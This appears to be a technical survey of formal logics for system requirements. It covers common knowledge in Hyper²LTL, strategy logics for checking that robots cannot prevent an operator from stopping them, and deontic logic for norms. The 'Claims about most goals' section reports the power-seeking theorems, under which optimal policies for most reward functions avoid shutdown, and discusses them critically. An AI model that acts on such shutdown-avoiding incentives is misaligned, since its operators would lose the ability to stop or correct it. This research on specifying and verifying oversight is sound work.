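Both agents know that the second signal is a, and each knows that the other knows. But agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows, because three links lead from the actual run to a b c d d d …, where the second signal is b. For larger n, the nearest such run is 2n − 3 links away, so no fixed number of nested "knows that" clauses is enough for every n. The first signal is a on all five runs, so that fact is common knowledge.

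### The smallest closed set

A computer cannot try every set of runs, but for common knowledge it only has to check the smallest closed set that contains π. Every other closed set that contains π includes this one, so if φ is true on every run in the larger set, it is also true on every run in the smallest.

Beutner and colleagues therefore define a fragment of Hyper²LTL in which each quantified set must be a smallest or largest set that satisfies some condition. More than one smallest set can satisfy a condition. For example, "X contains a run on which the robot parks" has a different smallest solution for each such run. They therefore restrict the fragment further to conditions that work as rules for adding runs, of the form "if certain runs are in the sets and are related in a certain way, then a certain run must be in X". Such rules always have a unique smallest solution, a least fixed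 point like those of the mu-calculus.

Their tool, HySO, approximates this set from below and above. It starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the runs that the rules require, so every stage is a subset of the right set. For an upper bound, it looks for any set that obeys the rules, since every such set contains the smallest one. An automata-learning algorithm proposes an automaton, and HySO checks whether the runs the automaton accepts obey the rules. If not, HySO gives the learner a counterexample. The upper bound works like an inductive invariant, but for runs rather than states. The learner can propose only sets that are safety properties in the technical sense, which Beutner and colleagues think is enough for almost all their examples.

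HySO uses the upper bound for "every run in X" and the lower bound for "some run in X", so its answers are correct even when the bounds differ. If φ is true on every run in the upper bound, it is common knowledge, and if it is false on some run in the lower bound, it is not. Otherwise, HySO refines the bounds and checks again, possibly forever, since the problem is undecidable.

In the example with four signals, HySO confirmed that the first signal is common knowledge. It needed 2n − 1 iterations, which took 1.2 seconds for n = 3 and 103 seconds for n = 100.

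Another test was the muddy children puzzle. At least one of n children has a muddy forehead, and each child sees every forehead except their own. In each round, the children who know whether they are muddy step forward. HySO checked whether every child's state was common knowledge after m rounds, and correctly found that this takes n rounds. The test went only up to four children, and each check took less than three seconds.

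Iteration alone sometimes never finishes. In a third group of tests, an event a happens at the first step and nothing happens afterwards, but a may swap places with the empty step next to it any number of times. To show that a happens at most once, iteration would have to add runs forever, because a can always move one step later. A learned upper bound can cover all these runs at once, and HySO used learning to prove two properties in this group, one in about one second and the other in about two.

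### Monitoring

HySO needs a complete description of the system, whereas a *monitor* observes only the runs that the system actually produces. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a monitor can conclude from those runs.

If the monitor watches a fixed number of runs side by side, quantifiers over sets add no expressive power. With ten runs, for example, a formula can replace a set with ten run variables that list its members. Monitoring is harder when a robot's finished runs arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. Each new run can only enlarge the smallest closed set, so once that set contains a run on which φ is false, φ can never become common knowledge and the monitor can report a violation. But the monitor can never confirm that φ is common knowledge, because the next run may be a counterexample.

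The paper's tool, MoSo, found violations in the muddy children puzzle with up to nine children in at most 0.4 seconds. When the formula quantifies over arbitrary sets instead of using a fixed point, MoSo has to try every subset of the runs, and it timed out after a minute with only four children. This is good evidence for the fixed-point fragment. The paper also compares MoSo with model checking, which could handle only four children. That comparison is less fair because the experiments allowed too few rounds for the children to reach common knowledge, so MoSo only had to find a counterexample, whereas a model checker can also prove that there is none.

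Violations also become harder to find as the children learn more. With six children, MoSo needed an average of 4 runs to find one before the first round and 127 after five rounds. Longer runs also slow MoSo down. In a test with a sender and a receiver, it took half a second for 35 runs of length 20, but almost four minutes for 155 runs of length 80.

### Runs that move at different speeds

*Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) names common knowledge and asynchronous hyperproperties as the two main examples of what HyperLTL cannot express. Suppose the light on the delivery robot's lid turns from green to red on every trip, but one step later for western addresses because their routes take longer to compute. The secrecy formula treats this delay as a leak because it compares the runs step by step. But visitors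 without a clock see the same colours in the same order, so the owner may want an asynchronous requirement that ignores the delay.

In Hyper²LTL, X can be defined as the smallest set that contains the run π and is closed under repeating a single state, and Y as the corresponding set for π′. The requirement is that some run in X and some run in Y show the same lights at every step. Beutner and colleagues use this method to translate AHLTL, an earlier logic for asynchronous hyperproperties, into Hyper²LTL. On one test program, HySO rejected the step-by-step version of such a requirement and proved the asynchronous version, each in less than a second.

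However, the translation seems to have a gap, because every run in X differs from π by only finitely many repetitions. If the light changes at every step on one run and at every second step on another, visitors without a clock see the same colours in the same order on both, but matching the runs takes infinitely many repetitions.

There are also alternatives to set quantifiers. Frenkel and colleagues cite ten papers on asynchronous extensions of HyperLTL, and in TLA one copy of a system can pause while the other takes steps.

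### An operator for common knowledge

One can also add common knowledge to LTL directly, as an operator C alongside the operators for individual knowledge. If Ordered becomes true when the operator gives the order and stays true, then the robots must satisfy

G (Halted → C Ordered)

This is much easier to read than the formula with X, and Beutner and colleagues show how to translate every formula of this logic into Hyper²LTL. But C can express only that a property holds on each run in X separately, while Hyper²LTL can also compare the runs in X with one another.

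Beutner and colleagues give the muddy children as an example, since their formula requires all runs in X to agree on who is muddy. This example is not convincing, because C can also express this by stating, for each child, that either it is common knowledge that she is muddy or it is common knowledge that she is not. The restriction matters more when a requirement relates two runs over many steps. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that a branching-time logic with operators for individual knowledge cannot express "p is true on one run up to and including a step where it is false on another, and the two runs agree on p from then on". HyperLTL can express this with only two quantifiers.

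## Requirements about every strategy or every goal

A robot can meet the requirement AG EF stopped even if stopping depends on a door that nobody opens, or on other robots that could get in the way. Suppose several robots share a building, and the owner requires that no group of them can prevent the operator from stopping them all. Whether a group can do this depends on every way its members might react to what has happened so far.

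A *strategy* is a function that gives a player's next action after every *history*, the finite sequence of states so far. If the individuals are histories, a strategy is a function on individuals, so "no strategy prevents a stop" contains a second-order quantifier. For a player with three possible actions, a strategy amounts to three sets of histories, one for each action. Monadic second-order logic over the tree of all histories can therefore quantify over strategies.

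### Alternating-time temporal logic

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, builds this quantifier into an operator. At each step every player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in group A have strategies, one each, that together make ψ true on every resulting run, whatever the other players do. In ATL, ψ is a single temporal operator applied to formulas about states. The larger logic ATL* allows any LTL formula as ψ.

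Let the players be the operator and a set R of robots, and let Stopped mean that every robot is standing still. The owner's requirement becomes

AG ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩ G ¬Stopped

The formula means that the robots never reach a state from which they have a joint strategy that rules out a stop. It refers only to the group of all robots, but it also covers smaller groups, because the whole group can enforce anything a smaller group can.

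A similar formula is stronger:

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F Stopped

Suppose the operator sends the stop command on one of two radio channels at each step, and the robots simultaneously choose one to jam. Any strategy for the robots fixes which channel they jam after each history, and the operator may happen to use the other. Any strategy for the operator likewise fixes a channel, which the robots may happen to jam. The first formula is therefore true and the second is false. Alur and colleagues give a game with the same structure and note that the difference disappears if only one player has a choice at each step.

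An owner probably wants the operator to have a reliable method, which the first formula does not guarantee. The second may be too strong, since an operator who picks channels by tossing a coin will eventually get through with probability 1. ATL excludes this method because it considers only strategies without randomness. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) object in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* that such strategies miss the essence of simultaneous choice.

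To check the first formula, a computer starts with the set of all states that are not stopped. It removes any state in which the robots have no joint move that keeps the system in the set whatever the operator does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The robots can prevent a stop from exactly the states that remain. In the notation of the mu-calculus, this set is

νZ (¬Stopped ∧ ⟨⟨R⟩⟩ X Z)

So a quantifier over sets of states can replace the quantifier over strategies. First-order logic is still not enough. If each robot has only one possible move in every state, the requirement reduces to AG EF stopped, which first-order logic cannot express.

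### Strategy Logic

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, made the quantifiers explicit for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended the logic to any number of players who may move at once. They write (a, x) for "player a follows strategy x". With two robots, the requirement at a given state is

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y (robot₁, x₁)(robot₂, x₂)(operator, y) F Stopped

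Moving ∃y to the front gives the stronger version, in which one strategy has to work against everything the robots might do. Both papers describe strategies as first-order objects, which is accurate if the individuals are strategies, just as HyperLTL is first-order if the individuals are runs.

Explicit variables allow a formula to use the same strategy twice. Suppose a robot starts in the lobby, and its owner wants it to have one program under which the operator can keep it out of the east wing forever, and can also keep it out of the west wing forever:

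∃x (∃y₁ (robot, x)(operator, y₁) G ¬East ∧ ∃y₂ (robot, x)(operator, y₂) G ¬West)

The closest ATL* formula is ⟨⟨robot, operator⟩⟩ G ¬East ∧ ⟨⟨robot, operator⟩⟩ G ¬West. This formula is also true of a robot that must choose a wing by itself and can never leave it, because each half may use a different program. Alur and colleagues state that no ATL* formula expresses a property of this form.

Mogavero and colleagues also let several players share a strategy. The formula

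∀x ∃y (robot₁, x)(robot₂, x)(operator, y) F Stopped

seems to mean that no program installed on both robots can prevent a stop, but it is weaker than that. Suppose the robots can block the stop command only by jamming both channels, one each. Two robots that follow the same strategy after the same history choose the same action, so they jam the same channel and the formula is true. Real robots with identical software could use their serial numbers to decide who jams which.

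The best-known use of Strategy Logic is to state that a *Nash equilibrium* exists, which is a combination of strategies that no player can improve on alone. Suppose two firms each own a robot with its own goal, W₁ or W₂, and write W₁(x₁, x₂) if the first goal is met when the robots follow x₁ and x₂. An equilibrium exists if

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (∀y₁ (W₁(y₁, x₂) → W₁(x₁, x₂)) ∧ ∀y₂ (W₂(x₁, y₂) → W₂(x₁, x₂)))

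A building's owner could add the condition that both robots obey stop commands under x₁ and x₂. The formula would then require a pair of obedient programs that neither firm has a reason to replace.

Expressing equilibria requires Strategy Logic in some games but not in others. The 2026 retrospective lists them among the properties ATL* cannot express, and Mogavero and colleagues say the same about games with many players. But the original paper proves that ATL* can express them when two players take turns. For example, an equilibrium in which both robots succeed exists exactly when ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(W₁ ∧ W₂) is true, because neither robot can do better than succeed. The formula that uses one program twice is therefore a clearer example of a requirement that needs Strategy Logic.

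Goals in Strategy Logic are LTL formulas, so it cannot express the requirement that an inspection occur at every even step of every run. The mu-calculus with ATL's operators can express this requirement but not the formula about the two wings. Monadic second-order logic over the tree of histories can express both.

### Players who see only part of the state

Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors, and the operator has a single chance to cut the power to one of them. One of the two switches would stop the robot, but the operator can be sure of choosing it only with a camera. Logics for *imperfect information* therefore require strategies to be *uniform*, meaning that a player must choose the same action after histories that look the same to that player. The algorithm above no longer works, because it picks a move for each state separately.

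No algorithm can check these requirements in general for a group of players who observe different things. Alur and colleagues reported this, citing an unpublished result by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their proof uses the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok in a game with three players. If "ok" means that the robots have not all stopped, the formula means that two robots can ensure that they never all stop.

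Dima and Ţiplea construct a game in which the first two players must simulate a computer with unlimited memory. The third player's choices determine which memory cell, or which boundary between neighbouring cells, a run follows. When the computer is working on the run's cell, player 1 must announce the computer's next operation or lose. Player 1 cannot tell this run from the one that follows the neighbouring boundary, so makes the same announcement there. Player 2 must then repeat it, and cannot tell the boundary from the next cell. Information that the computer has moved to the next cell thus passes from run to run, much as knowledge did along the chains of runs in the proof about common knowledge. The first two players can keep "ok" true forever exactly when the computer never halts.

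An engineer can avoid this problem by assuming that the robots see everything, which is cautious because robots that see less cannot do more. The operator's limited view still matters, so the engineer should use the stronger formula, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F Stopped, with a uniform strategy. Alur and colleagues prove that formulas about single players with partial views are decidable when the players take turns and each player can observe whether their own goal has been met.

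*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) presents a larger decidable class. It attaches a view to each strategy quantifier and requires each nested quantifier to have a view at least as detailed as that of the quantifier enclosing it. The formula ∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y above qualifies if robot 2 sees everything robot 1 sees and the operator sees everything robot 2 sees. Because the view belongs to the quantifier and not to the player, a formula can describe a robot that loses a sensor partway through.

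The known results for checking a finite system are as follows.

| Logic | Difficulty of model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL* | doubly exponential time | Alur and colleagues |
| Strategy Logic with one goal per formula | doubly exponential time | Mogavero and colleagues |
| Full Strategy Logic | a tower of exponentials that grows with the formula | Mogavero and colleagues |
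| ATL, single players with partial views | exponential time | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL, groups with partial views | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |
| Strategy Logic, ordered views | a tower of exponentials that grows with the formula | Berthon and colleagues |

The towers come from alternating quantifiers. The algorithms represent strategies as labelled trees and build an automaton that accepts the trees making the formula true. Each switch between "for all" and "there is" can make that automaton exponentially larger. The owner's requirement has only one goal, so it avoids the tower. Even for full Strategy Logic, Mogavero and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the system, and requirements are usually much shorter than systems. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) also mentions a fragment with "simple goals"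 that is more expressive than ATL and no harder to check.

### Claims about most goals

So far we have assumed that the robots might do anything. If they pursue goals, they are more likely to behave in some ways than in others, but an owner may not know their goals. The owner might then want to know what the robots would do under every goal, or under most goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem of the second kind. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and, unlike a reward machine, has no memory. The theorem applies to environments with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down. For most reward functions in such an environment, the optimal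 policy keeps a range of options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

"Most" needs a definition because there are infinitely many reward functions. The *orbit* of a reward function consists of that function and every function obtained by rearranging its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) states that, under the theorem's conditions, power-seeking is optimal for at least half of the functions in every reward function's orbit.

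Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there, and only its long-run average reward counts. It will choose whichever of these four final states has the highest reward. If a reward function makes switching off the only best choice, swapping the rewards of "off" and the first room gives a function that makes that room the only best choice. Different functions remain different after the swap, so switching off can be the only best choice for at most half of the orbit (the set of reward functions obtained by rearranging the same four rewards among the states). If the four rewards are all different, switching off is best for exactly a quarter of the orbit, and staying on is best for the other three quarters.

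The theorem needs a quantifier that counts reward functions, because some of them favour "off", so staying on is not optimal for every reward function. For the robot with four final states, however, a reward function is just four real numbers with 24 possible orders, so a long first-order sentence about real numbers can express the same claim. The general theorem covers environments of every size, which no fixed number of variables can do.

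The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the model distinguishes nine places where the robot could switch itself off but only three rooms where it could stay on, three quarters of each orbit with twelve different rewards favours switching off. Developers also do not pick rewards by shuffling them at random. A share of an orbit is therefore not the probability that a particular robot will resist its operator. The theorem does, however, refute the idea that only unusual goals would give a robot a reason to resist.

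Another objection is that trained systems rarely follow optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing a system's parameters can redirect its choices. It also raises "at least half" to "at least three quarters" in one of Turner and colleagues' examples. Dropping optimality answers the objection, but "most" now refers to parameter settings, which training does not pick at random either.

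### Programs, plans and strategies

"For every program the robots might run" needs only first-order logic if the vocabulary includes arithmetic, even though it sounds like "for every strategy". If the actions are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the plan "3, then 1, then 2" can be coded as 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the plan. A program is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded the same way. First-order formulas with addition and multiplication can also express "program n gives output k on input m". A quantifier over programs therefore becomes a quantifier over numbers, so proofs about successor programs can stay within first-order arithmetic.

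Strategies cannot all be coded as numbers, because a strategy must give an action after each of infinitely many histories. Given any numbered list of strategies, one can construct a strategy that is not on the list by making it differ from the first on the first history, from the second on the second history, and so on. Each history is finite and can be coded as a number, but "for every strategy" still quantifies over functions on those numbers.

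The difference does not matter for a finite system in which everyone sees the whole state. Alur and colleagues note that if a group has a strategy that enforces an ATL* goal, it also has one that uses only finite memory, and such a strategy can be coded as a number. ATL goals require no memory beyond the current state. If the system has 40 states and the robots have three joint moves in each, they have 3⁴⁰ such strategies, or about 12 quintillion. The quantifier then amounts to a finite but very long list of cases. Finite memory is also enough for Strategy Logic on these systems. Its formulas translate into monadic second-order logic over trees, and Rabin proved that if any sets satisfy such a formula, then some sets that a finite automaton can describe also satisfy it.

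For groups with partial views, finite-memory strategies are not always enough to win. If they were enough in Dima and Ţiplea's game, an algorithm could list them and test each one, and it would eventually find a winning strategy whenever the computer simulated by the game runs forever. No algorithm can recognise every program that runs forever, so some of these games have winning strategies but none with finite memory. Those winning strategies are still ordinary programs, so "for every program" covers them, but "for every finite-memory strategy" does not.

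If an engineer also fixes how much memory each robot has, only finitely many strategies are left, and Berthon and colleagues note that model checking for ATL becomes decidable again. The bound has to include everything a robot can use to store information. A robot with a small memory and access to a remote server may have strategies that the check does not cover.

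## Whether temporal logic can state obligations and permissions

*Norms* are rules of conduct (obligations, prohibitions and permissions), and *deontic logic* is the study of how to reason about them. Unlike the requirements discussed so far, which a robot either meets or fails, a norm can stay in force after someone breaks it, and another norm may cover what they should do next. Suppose the delivery robot must stop on command, and must sound its horn if it fails to stop. A robot that keeps rolling with its horn sounding has broken the first rule and followed the second.

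### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to propositional logic, O, for "it is obligatory that". "It is permitted that p" is written ¬O¬p, and "it is forbidden that p" is written O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains these operators with possible worlds. Each world w has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everyone meets all the obligations in force in w. Op is true in w if p is true in every acceptable world, and p is permitted if it is true in at least one. Since w need not be one of its own acceptable worlds, people in w can break their obligations. Every world has at least one acceptable world, so Op and O¬p are never both true in the same world.

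This is first-order logic with worlds as the individuals. Let Acc(w, v) mean that v is acceptable from w. Then O p is true in w when

∀v (Acc(w, v) → p(v))

and the condition that acceptable worlds always exist is ∀w ∃v Acc(w, v). Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, use a translation of this kind to pass deontic problems to Hyper, a first-order theorem prover. In one example, one hospital robot can switch off a patient's life support and another can delay pain medication. Of four codes of ethics, only the one that forbids both acts guarantees the best outcome. The guarantee covers only the acceptable worlds, however, so it is no evidence that real robots would follow the code.

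### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out a problem in 1963 with four sentences about a man named Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O go
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell)
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O¬tell
4. He does not go: ¬go

The third sentence is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only when someone has broken another obligation. All four sentences could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply O tell and the last two imply O¬tell, which is a contradiction.

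Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the second sentence becomes go → O tell, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. For the same reason, the fourth sentence would also imply that if Jones goes, he ought *not* to tell them. If the third becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from the first. Furbach and colleagues show how Hyper can detect both kinds of failure, using a version of the paradox about theft and punishment.

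If obligations are instead allowed to conflict, a single conflict makes everything obligatory in any logic of this type, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The original formulas also imply O(go ∧ ¬tell), so Jones ought to turn up unannounced. In the encyclopedia's example, someone ought both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

This happens because standard deontic logic divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so the logic cannot rank the worlds in which he stays at home.

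### The Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may also be unsuitable for norms. The argument uses a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

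Let C mean that a court order is in force, A that someone collects personal information, B that they destroy it unread, and D that they collect medical information. The Act then classifies situations as follows.

| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| no C, no A, no D | compliant |
| no C, A, B, no D | weakly compliant, because B makes up for A |
| no C, A, no B | not compliant |
| no C, D | not compliant |

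The last row applies even to someone who destroys the personal information. Section 2 excuses them for collecting it, but they never had permission to collect it, which section 3 requires. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

To write the Act in LTL, Governatori expresses a ban on A as G ¬A. Since permission is the absence of a ban, "A is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A. A new operator handles the excuse. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some step and B happens then or later. After some adjustments for exceptions, the Act becomes

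N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)

N2: C → F A

N3: G ¬A → G ¬D

N4: F A → F D

In one run, there is no court order at any step, and someone collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. N1 is true because B follows A, N2 because there is no court order, N3 because A happens, and N4 because D happens. The run satisfies all four formulas even though it breaks section 3.

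The formulas can also be false on compliant runs. If the person on this run does not collect medical information, the run becomes weakly compliant, but N4 is false because A happens and D never does. N2 is false of anyone who obtains a court order and never uses it.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the mistake lies in translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They classify the runs directly, with three ordinary LTL formulas:

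- Fully compliant: G (C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. Governatori's run satisfies the third, because D happens without a court order.

Governatori had already conceded that the example shows a flaw in one formalisation, not in LTL itself. But he considers such after-the-fact classification useless, because people must first work out which norms apply when, and checking a system against formulas derived from that same system reveals nothing. The second objection does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, who derived their formulas from the Act. Checking a new company's software against those formulas could reveal an unnoticed violation.

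The first complaint is fair. Section 3 mentions *permission* to collect personal information, but its formula, G (¬C → ¬D), mentions only the court order, because whoever wrote it had worked out that a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament amended section 1 to allow collection with the person's consent, section 3 could stay the same, but someone would have to notice that its formula needed changing.

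An engineer could add propositions PermA and PermD to the vocabulary and write

G (PermA ↔ C) ∧ G (PermD ↔ PermA) ∧ G (D → PermD)

The amendment would then change only the first part. This is the same technique as adding a symbol for reachability or a variable for the robot's mode. But LTL treats PermA as an arbitrary label, so the engineer has to specify every connection between permissions, bans and violations.

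### Why a stronger logic of runs would not help

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, confirm part of Governatori's suspicion by proving that no LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory when q" and be true on exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. If one could, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it. A run that complies with the obligation would therefore satisfy both the formula and its negation.

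The proof is not specific to LTL. It also works for monadic second-order and higher-order formulas about a run, because no run can satisfy both a formula and its negation in those logics either. The problem is therefore not a lack of expressive power. Whether a norm is in force is a separate question from whether anyone has broken it, and a record of what happened may not be enough to answer either question without already knowing the norms.

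What LTL can express is compliance. For a single obligation this is easy, since G (q → p) is true on exactly the compliant runs. Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder. For the robot, there are two candidates:

Full compliance: G (Stop → ¬Motor)

Weak compliance: G ((Stop ∧ Motor) → Horn)

Full compliance makes the horn rule redundant, because a robot that always stops never has to sound its horn. Weak compliance lets the robot ignore every stop command as long as it sounds its horn. Neufeld and colleagues prove the general result that deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation changes nothing under full compliance, and deleting the original obligation usually changes nothing under weak compliance. Weak compliance may suit a law about compensation, but not "do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently".

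They also wrote an algorithm that derives LTL formulas from norms in *defeasible deontic logic*, whose rules can have exceptions and priorities. For each combination of propositions, a theorem prover works out what is obligatory, and the algorithm forbids the combinations that break an obligation. The algorithm takes exponential time, but it runs only once, before training. It automates much of the reasoning that Governatori said people would have to do.

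They tried the algorithm on a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. One set of norms told the merchant to avoid dangerous areas and, if in one, to negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. Under full compliance the merchant could not leave home, because every way out led through danger. Under weak compliance its best route went through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one. A separate program that consulted a theorem prover before every move produced the behaviour they wanted. (They picked the best routes under the LTL formulas by hand, because the software for enforcing such formulas was still under development.)

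### Ranking worlds

The robot's owner prefers stopping to rolling on with the horn, and prefers that to rolling on silently. A single true-or-false formula cannot express these three grades, but a ranking of worlds can. A *dyadic* deontic logic has a two-place operator, O(ψ/φ), for "ψ is obligatory given φ". One way to interpret it is that ψ is true in all the best worlds where φ is true:

∀v ((φ(v) ∧ ∀u (φ(u) → v ≥ u)) → ψ(v))

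Here v ≥ u means that v is at least as good as u. Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells his neighbours, followed by those where he goes without telling them, those where he stays at home without telling them, and those where he tells them he is coming but stays at home. Then he ought to go, he ought to tell them given that he goes, and he ought not to tell them given that he does not go. These obligations are consistent with the fact that he stays at home, and the definition is first-order.

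Carmo and Jones designed a dyadic logic for contrary-to-duty obligations with a more general structure. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) describes it in detail. The logic identifies a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. A function ob takes a set of worlds, the context, and returns the collection of propositions that are obligatory in that context. O(ψ/φ) is true when the set of worlds where ψ is true belongs to the collection that ob returns for the set of worlds where φ is true.

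The formulas of this logic are propositional, and only their interpretation is higher-order. Standard deontic logic needs a relation between worlds, but ob relates sets of worlds to sets of worlds. The conditions on ob quantify over sets of worlds, and one of them is third-order because it quantifies over collections of such sets. Benzmüller and colleagues translate the logic into higher-order logic with Henkin semantics and prove that a formula is valid exactly when its translation is. Existing provers can therefore reason about these norms. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) embeds both this logic and standard deontic logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

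Carmo and Jones also distinguish *ideal* obligations, which depend on what could have happened, from *actual* obligations, which depend on what is still open given people's decisions. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, he has an ideal obligation to go and tell his neighbours and an actual obligation not to tell them. These do not contradict each other because they use different operators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. Jones cannot follow both. If only actual obligations count, he can escape his duty to go by deciding not to.

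Three of the conditions on ob in Carmo and Jones's latest system also lead to an absurd result, which Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*. Suppose that a student ought to get an A, given a grade of A or B, and ought to get a C, given a grade of C or D.

- In both contexts, the student ought to get "A or C", because only the part of a proposition that is possible in the context matters.
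- An obligation that is in force in two contexts is also in force in their union. So given any grade from A to D, the student ought to get "A or C".
- An obligation remains in force in any narrower context where it can still be met. So given a B, C or D, the student ought to get "A or C", which now means a C.

If the grades are ranked, the last step fails: it does not follow that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C rather than a B. "A or C" was obligatory only because A was the best of the four grades, and once A is impossible, the best grade is B.

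The strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system has a worse problem, because it cannot represent Jones's situation. Kjos-Hanssen gives a computer-checked proof that in each of its finite models, either nothing is obligatory, or only what is already certain is obligatory, or the only real obligation is to avoid one particular world. He also proves that under three of the conditions, the model with the fewest obligations that represents a duty and its fallback in effect ranks worlds in three levels, with those that meet the duty first, then those that meet only the fallback, then the rest. So representing Chisholm's paradox requires more than one grade of bad world, but it does not require higher-order logic.

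### Obligations that change over time

A logic can also have operators for both time and obligation. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine the LTL operators X and U with [a], for "agent a sees to it that", and Oₐ, for "a ought to see to it that". ("STIT" stands for "see to it that".) At each step, some of the actions open to an agent are allowed, and Oₐ φ is true if all of them ensure φ. Writing Mₐ φ for ¬Oₐ ¬φ, section 3 of the Privacy Act becomes

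G (Mₐ [a] D ↔ Mₐ [a] A)

This logic includes permission, and one permission depends on another. A borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid is written (Oₐ [a] Interest) U Repaid.

The logic can also describe the power to create obligations. Let ◇ mean "it is possible, given what has happened so far". For an operator o and a robot r, the formula

◇ [o] X Oᵣ [r] Stopped

means that the operator can act now so that at the next step the robot ought to see to it that it is standing still. LTL can require the robot to react to a stop command, but it has no operator for the authority behind the command. Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ expresses physical possibility, which is not the same as legal power.

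They prove that their logic is decidable and has sound and complete axioms. A logic can therefore express permissions, and norms that depend on other norms, without quantifiers in its formulas. But Oₐ still only divides actions into allowed and forbidden ones. If the robot ignores a stop command, its duty to sound the horn can begin at the next step without contradiction. Putting duties at different steps does not resolve "if you kill, kill gently", because both duties apply to the same act.

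*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses another logic of this family for agents whose actions have uncertain results. It describes those results in a probabilistic temporal logic, so a model checker for that logic can help determine what the agent ought to do.

### Training agents to follow norms

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, avoid the problem of representing obligations by using temporal logic only to detect violations. Each norm has an LTL formula over finite runs that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm, and the agent then receives a penalty. Rewarding compliance instead may lead an agent to prolong its run to collect more rewards, because it complies with a conditional norm even when the condition never arises.

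The idea resembles a proposal by the logician Alan Ross Anderson. He defined "p is obligatory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to mean that necessarily, if p is false, someone has violated a norm or become liable to a penalty. For the robot, the formulas and penalties might be

F (Stop ∧ Motor): 100

F (Stop ∧ Motor ∧ ¬Horn): 40

A robot that stops gets no penalty, one that ignores a single command while sounding its horn gets a penalty of 100, and one that ignores it silently gets a penalty of 140. The owner's ranking of these three outcomes comes from the penalties rather than from either formula.

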